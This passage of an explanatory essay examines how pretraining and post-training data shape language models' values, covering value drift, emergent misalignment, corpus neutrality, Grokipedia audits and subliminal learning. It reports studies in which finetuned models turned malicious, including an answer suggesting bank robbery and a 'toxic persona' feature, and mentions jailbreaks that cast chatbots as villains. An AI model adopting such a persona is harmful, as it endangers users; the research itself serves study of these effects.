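Their argument treats a language model as a compression program. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 4.3 bits at 0.05. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file. A model with limited capacity can't fit all its training text perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset well, much as a government with a fixed budget might get more from investing in a city than in a village. If a small new dataset then disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to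 that dataset's size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further. According to figures from Ceron and colleagues, Olmo 3 was trained on about 1,350 times as much pretraining text as example conversations, so a disturbance would change its fit to the conversations about 1,350 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

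That number shouldn't be taken literally. The proof assumes that a model learns all its datasets together, but real models are trained on the conversations last, when training tends to have the most influence. The proof also relies on an assumption about how the text in each dataset is distributed, which the researchers say needs testing.

Their experiments used fairly small models, such as Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In one, they saved three successive versions of a model during finetuning and trained each version on answers written by another. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though some margins were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it isn't a pure measure of how easily a model returns to its earlier state.

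In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This is good evidence that the good behaviour was fragile, but weaker evidence that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour, because training on unsafe answers pushes a model towards them whatever it learned in pretraining. Later training on harmless data would be a better test, and Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can also weaken safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the argument to individual training examples, and reports that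 some cause more of this reversion than others.

### Opinions that change within hours of training

The best evidence that post-training matters comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). The study tracked how four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, through each stage of post-training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

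Training on example conversations changed these stances substantially and early. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72 percent of its relevant answers were neutral. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that probability was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training steps. Alpaca contains model-written instructions and answers, and 67 percent of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 percentage points. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in values was a side effect.

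Preference feedback then had less influence, but some of its effects were still large. On climate change, training with a reward model raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the new model with the old one, raised it by 27, both more than Alpaca's effect on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference feedback with two standard datasets as minimal, which is too strong for these results.

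The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in length, tone or style but expressed much the same values. So they took 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets, had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each prompt, and consistently rewarded one side. When DPO rewarded support for immigration, which the model already tended to express, support rose by 53 points. When it rewarded opposition, the model moved only part of the way. SimPO raised support by 15 points, and training with a reward model changed almost nothing until the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the old model. These results are what one would expect from the formula, since the old probabilities still count.

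### Do these studies conflict?

Ji and colleagues measured something different from Bhatia and colleagues, so their results can both hold even though they seem to contradict each other. *Value Drifts*, by Bhatia and colleagues, records what a model answers during and after each stage of post-training. Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments test how easily more training undoes a change. A model could adopt a new stance in the first tenth of its finetuning and lose it just as quickly under further training.

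The results on reward models are also more consistent with *Value Drifts* than the papers' titles suggest. If the two answers in a typical preference pair express similar values, the comparisons contain little information about values, and the model will mostly keep the values it already had. Those came from the example conversations in *Value Drifts*, and from Llama or Gemma in the reward models.

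Findings differ on how thoroughly example conversations replace what a model learned earlier. The contrast between love and freedom existed in the pretrained models and survived the companies' post-training. Perhaps few of the conversations in that training concerned it, while many of WildChat's and Alpaca's answers dealt directly with the topics in the questionnaire. Bhatia and colleagues left the contribution of pretraining to later research, so they can't say how much pretraining still influenced the new answers. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's political leanings already matched its pretraining text before post-training began, but the conversations used in its post-training leaned the same way as that text.

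Post-training data can also reflect what another model learned in pretraining. GPT-3.5 wrote WildChat's neutral answers, and its training, including its pretraining corpus, shaped how it wrote them.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

Later training sometimes brings out behaviour that its examples don't contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o turned malicious after training on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

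In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with a list that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Mild misalignment still appeared when 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was wrong and the rest was correct.

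The effect also appeared in OpenAI's o3-mini when researchers trained it only by rewarding its own inaccurate answers. A model instructed to be wrong had written the earlier examples, so their wording could have contained hidden malice, but a reward score leaves little room for that. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona". A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible to bad examples as the ordinary one, which suggests that safety training had not removed whatever the examples brought out.

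The earlier arithmetic about guessing an author shows how this could happen. Suppose the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the assistant is careful rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is four times as likely as a careful one to give each piece of bad advice. After seven pieces, the odds slightly favour malice, because 4⁷ is 16,384. Finetuning is much less efficient than this ideal calculation, but it also favours any persona that makes the examples more probable, and the model then takes on that persona's other habits too.

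### The villain in the model

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They trained the autoencoder on the base model's activity while that model processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then selected the 1,000 that became most active after the bad training and tested each by strengthening it in the original GPT-4o.

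The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. In one of the passages that activate it most, two wartime airmen joke about firing at mansions on a mountainside. The feature also responds to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's restrictions by asking it to play a disreputable character. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o talk like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour of the misaligned models. Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

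The toxic persona feature increased more in every misaligned model in the study than in any of the others. The increase was noticeable even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, a level at which the model gave no misaligned answers on the test.

The damage was also easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model for 35 steps, with four examples of secure code per step, reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. The same number of steps with correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 percent. The health advice had therefore largely suppressed the malicious persona, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Such quick changes in both directions are hard to explain unless the model keeps both personas available and training mostly changes which one it uses.

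Losing the good character seems to matter as well as gaining the bad one. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, showed that strengthening some features that had become less active made misaligned models aligned again. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found the same in smaller open models. Strengthening a Llama feature connected with claims to be an assistant reduced the share of misaligned answers from 23 to 2 percent.

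Vetter and colleagues also found that strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after training on bad advice. To find the kind of text behind this and 22 other harmful features in four models, they searched a million web documents from Olmo 3's corpus for those that activated the features most strongly. Many of these documents described fictional villains, often on fan sites, or dealt with domination and abuse. Others were sarcastic or cynical pieces on many topics.

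But training on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. Training Gemma 3 on conversations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised its rate to 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. Conversations based on random documents gave 4.0 percent, so both the villainous content and the conversational form mattered. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written datasets hardly activated the toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues suggest that finetuning may connect a character the model already knows to the role of assistant, and that conversations with an assistant do this more directly than a fan page does.

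Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before any bad training helped predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. This gives some support to the idea that the character was already in the model before that training.

The link to particular texts is still only a correlation. The developers of the four open models haven't published their corpora, so Olmo 3's served as a substitute, and OpenAI likewise interpreted its features with a public collection of web pages. Comparing the same features before and after finetuning also can't reveal a feature that the finetuning created, a limitation Marks and colleagues warn about. The direct test would be to remove the villains from a corpus, pretrain a model on the rest and then finetune it on the bad car advice, but Vetter and colleagues could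 not afford to run it.

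## Can a corpus be made objective?

Deciding what belongs in an objective corpus is harder than identifying fictional villains to remove. A developer could reasonably want the corpus to be accurate, even-handed and independent, but these goals conflict even on a simple medical question.

### One drug, three corpora

Suppose 100 people each write one document about a drug. Ninety call it safe and ten call it harmful, but the best clinical trials indicate a 95 percent chance that it is harmful. A developer could keep the documents as they are, give each side half the text, or set each side's share of the text according to the evidence.

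| Corpus | Text calling the drug safe | Text calling it harmful | Weight of a "harmful" document relative to a "safe" one |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 9 |
| Weighted by evidence | 5% | 95% | 171 |

A model trained on the first corpus would call the drug safe 90 percent of the time when it had no clue about the author. That reflects what people write, but it is wrong about the drug. The second corpus is even-handed, but its balance matches neither what people write nor what the trials found. A model trained on the third would be right about the drug, but it would give a bad answer to a doctor who asked what her patients had probably read. The third corpus also depends on the judgment of whoever assessed the trials, and the developer would have to repeat its ten documents very often or generate more like them.

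Keeping all 100 documents and adding the trial reports would probably be better, with an explanation of why so many people are wrong (perhaps they copied the manufacturer's leaflet). The model could then learn both what people believe and what the trials found, and post-training could teach it which to use in an answer. The models that answered more truthfully as "Professor Smith" had learned something like this distinction. Somebody still has to judge whether the trials are good, but medicine has ways of checking that.

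Now suppose the documents are about whether doctors should be allowed to help a dying patient end her life, again with 90 in favour and ten against. The developer can still keep the text as written, but can't weight it by evidence, because no trial measures whether the practice is right. As with free childcare, studies could inform the debate, for example by measuring how often patients change their minds or feel pressure from relatives, but they couldn't settle it.

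Giving each position an equal share of the text also requires the developer to decide how many positions there are. If some supporters of assisted dying would allow it only for the dying and others for anyone with an unbearable illness, there are arguably two positions in favour and one against, so supporters get two-thirds of the text instead of half. The developer could instead base the shares on opinion polls, but would then have to choose a country and a year.

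### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI can be fully neutral, partly because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. They add that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. There are also technical obstacles, because people with opinions write the training text and rate the model's answers.

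They still think neutrality is worth approximating, and propose eight ways to do it. The table applies them to the question about dying patients.

| Approximation | What the assistant or its developer would do | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Describe the current law instead | This may seem to endorse the law |
| Reasonable pluralism | Present all reasonable views | Somebody decides which are reasonable |
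| Output transparency | Take a side and label the answer as one-sided | The answer may persuade anyway |
| Uniform neutrality | Treat all users and similar topics alike | Some users need a more personal answer |
| Reflective neutrality | Adopt each user's own leaning | This may entrench it |
| System transparency | Publish the assistant's general leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer assistants with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers |

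None of these requires a neutral corpus. Reasonable pluralism does require the model to be able to present each view as its supporters would, so the corpus needs enough good writing from every side, which is easier to achieve than equal amounts.

Fisher and colleagues also describe an opposing view, that some forms of neutrality are possible. A government might justify its rules without claiming that any one way of life is best, even if the rules help some people more than others. Similarly, a developer could adopt a rule such as "keep articles that name their sources" for reasons that both sides accept, and apply it regardless of who benefits. Anyone who accepts a few shared values, such as tolerance, could call this rule neutral. This seems the most useful notion of neutrality for a corpus, because critics can check whether the developer applied the rule consistently. But it wouldn't satisfy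 someone who wants both sides to end up with the same amount of text.

### Removing, labelling and adding text

Deleting text is the simplest remedy. Tilde, the Latvian company that developed *TildeOpen LLM*, used blocklists of websites linked to propaganda, including sites banned with the help of Latvia's media regulator. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde had a program sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, then removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. These clusters made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

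The second step removes text by topic, whatever its stance. If 80 of 100 Russian articles about the war support the Kremlin, deleting the topic also deletes the 20 that criticise it. A gay Russian's memoir could be deleted for the same reason. The model then learns about these subjects mostly from text in other languages, so the developers have replaced one government's influence with their own judgement and that of a neighbouring state. That may well be a good choice for a Latvian company in wartime, but at best it makes the corpus more accurate, and hardly more independent.

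A developer can instead keep the bad text and label it. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used a reward model to score the training text, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each piece, and trained a model on the result. Prompting that model with the "good" marker cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten. Labeling also preserves pages that a filter would delete by mistake.

Later results are less consistent. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method, which labels each training text as toxic or non-toxic and then prompts the model for non-toxic text. On prompts about minorities and disabled people, the toxicity of the model's output fell from 41.4 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale. On a second set of prompts, it fell only from 31.2 to 30.1. The labels also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Labelling false claims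 may not work reliably either, since in *Believe It or Not* models came to believe documents that opened with a warning that they were false.

Adding missing text avoids deciding what to delete, but the text has to exist. Tilde repeated documents in small languages up to about 2.4 times, which raised Latvian from 9.8 to 22.9 billion tokens. Latgalian, a regional language of Latvia, had only about 10 million tokens, compared with 397 billion for English. Repetition gives existing Latgalian writers more influence but adds no new ones. Scanning archives or paying people to write would add some, but would cost much more per token. Generating text is cheap, and it worked well for examples of good AI conduct, where developers know what they want. But a generated account of what Latgalian villagers think would mostly repeat how the model already describes them.

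### When bad text helps

Deleting offensive text from the training data can make a model harder to correct later. Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below are for prompts about minorities and disabled people, and lower is better.

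| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering pushes the model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while it writes. If that direction overlaps with the direction for something harmless, the push disturbs both. If v and w are unit vectors in the two directions, a push of size α along v also moves the activity by α(v · w) along w, which is 80 percent of the push if the overlap is 0.8 and 10 percent if it is 0.1. In a very small artificial model, this overlap shrank as a rare kind of text became more common. Li and colleagues think the 4chan posts similarly helped the OLMo model represent toxicity separately from other things, which let them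 suppress it with less damage.

With steering, the advantage over the clean model was largest when about 10 percent of the training text came from 4chan. However, strong steering raised the loss on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment concerned abuse, which people recognise fairly easily, so it doesn't show that propaganda or false medical claims would be equally easy to suppress. Still, it fits the odd result of Tice and colleagues, whose model improved most in post-training when its pretraining text had included examples of bad AI behaviour throughout.

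### Rewriting the record

In June 2025, Elon Musk proposed having his company xAI's model, Grok, rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then training a new model on the result. That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, which Musk presented as a correction to Wikipedia's bias. Grokipedia is a product for readers, and outsiders don't know how much of it xAI uses as training text. But it is the best available example of what such rewriting produces.

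Much of the first version of Grokipedia was copied from Wikipedia. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected nearly all of its 885,000 articles and found that 56 percent carried a notice saying they were adapted from Wikipedia. An article on an Indian power station had no such notice but reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Agreement between the two encyclopedias is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

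The sources changed more than the text did. About 5.5 percent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, compared with 0.6 percent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times. Wikipedia's blacklist is a biased measure here, and Triedman does contract work for a Wikimedia company, but reliability ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result.

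Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited topics. Grokipedia had 21 references per thousand words and Wikipedia had 35. Where the articles differed most, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right than Wikipedia's, especially on politics, history and religion. Piacente (2026), in *Grokipedia, la “Wikipedia” de Musk, privilegia contenidos de derecha, según un estudio*, reports that in the published version of the study, Grokipedia's sources still lean left overall, much like Wikipedia's. The scores for political leaning reflect a news outlet's reputation in the United States, not the content of the cited article.

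Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models read articles from Wikipedia and a later version of Grokipedia about 1,394 government politicians from around the world. The models rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased for or against the politician, and 30 percent of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles tended to flatter politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's had a weaker tendency to flatter those from socially liberal parties. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased. The four models gave the same rating in only about a quarter of cases, and nobody has compared their ratings with people's, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than the percentages.

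The newest audit, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026), describes the slant differently. It compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians by estimating how conservative each biography's author seems. On both sites, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seems, but the increase is about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Posztos concludes that Grokipedia exaggerates differences and does not favour a party. But nine in ten Republicans' biographies and about half of the Democrats' seem more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. With equal numbers from each party, that would be 70 percent of all biographies, so Grokipedia also shifts to the right overall. Whether this corrects Wikipedia or distorts it depends on where one thinks Wikipedia stood politically.

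Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Its worse problem may be that readers can't see or contest its decisions as they can on Wikipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, sampled 34,519 pages and found no decisions on suggested edits after late April. The log also listed some edits as rejected even though the articles had included them. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) that editing has since resumed.

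### How a rewriter passes on its slant

A model that rewrites an article has to choose what to leave out, which source to believe and whether to write "investment" or "handout". Each choice may be defensible, but the same model makes all of them, so its errors all point the same way. Suppose that in each round of rewriting, a fraction u of the documents against free childcare come out in favour, and a fraction v of those in favour come out against. If s is the share in favour before a round, the share afterwards is

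s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u

With u at 10 percent and v at 2 percent, a corpus that starts at 30 percent in favour reaches 68 percent after ten rounds, and one that starts at 50 percent reaches 74 percent. Both approach u/(u + v), or 83 percent, which doesn't depend on what people originally wrote.

Rewriting also removes evidence about reliability. Once one model has corrected every document, the documents agree even where the model was wrong, so their agreement no longer helps a later model learn which claims are accurate.

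These effects leave traces that a careful reader could find, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, may not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model is told, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then writes only sequences of numbers. A "student" model finetuned on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in some small open models.

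Cloud and colleagues found that it generally requires the teacher and student to come from the same base model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's have since changed by a small amount Δ. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's parameters by δ = ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. Then

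Δ · δ = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the outputs are only numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

This makes the effect less of a worry for a corpus that many developers share, since most would train unrelated models on it. It would matter more if a company finetuned a model on text written by a closely related model. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a kind of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, subliminal learning may not occur in pretraining on rewritten text. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works, so the explanation is harder to check for the GPT models. Visible slant can spread without these conditions. Training Qwen3-8B on Grokipedia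 changed whose arguments it accepted, even though Qwen3-8B and Grok belong to different families.

### What governments ask for and outsiders can check

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Large companies have to name their main public datasets and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they collected from, by amount of text. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

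A list of the domains in a corpus would show whether the corpus relies heavily on a few news sites. It could still miss much of a government's influence, because most of the state-coordinated Chinese text that Waight and colleagues found was on other kinds of site. It also wouldn't show which pages passed the filters or how often the model trained on each.

The United States government sets requirements for language models' answers, but only for models that federal agencies buy. An executive order of July 2025 requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and request documentation from vendors. Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement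 partly by disclosing information such as the model's standing instructions and test results, without publishing the corpus.

The order refers to intention, so a slant that a model picked up from its corpus by accident may not break the rule. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Many people would dispute that, which illustrates Fisher and colleagues' argument that a demand for neutrality takes positions of its own. They would prefer a "political nutrition label" that reports a model's leanings on several scales. It would have separate versions for different countries and languages, and would also describe the training text and the people who rated the answers.

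Outsiders could produce part of such a label, because they can question any public model. Finding the cause of a leaning is much harder. Memorisation tests, like those with novels and state-media phrases, can show that a model's training text contained a certain wording, but not what share of the corpus took each side or what the filters removed. Vlahos and colleagues had all the Grokipedia articles they needed but still couldn't tell whether Grokipedia's slant came from Grok's training text or from xAI's instructions to Grok. Checking that would require access to both the text and the instructions, which xAI could give to an independent auditor without making either public.
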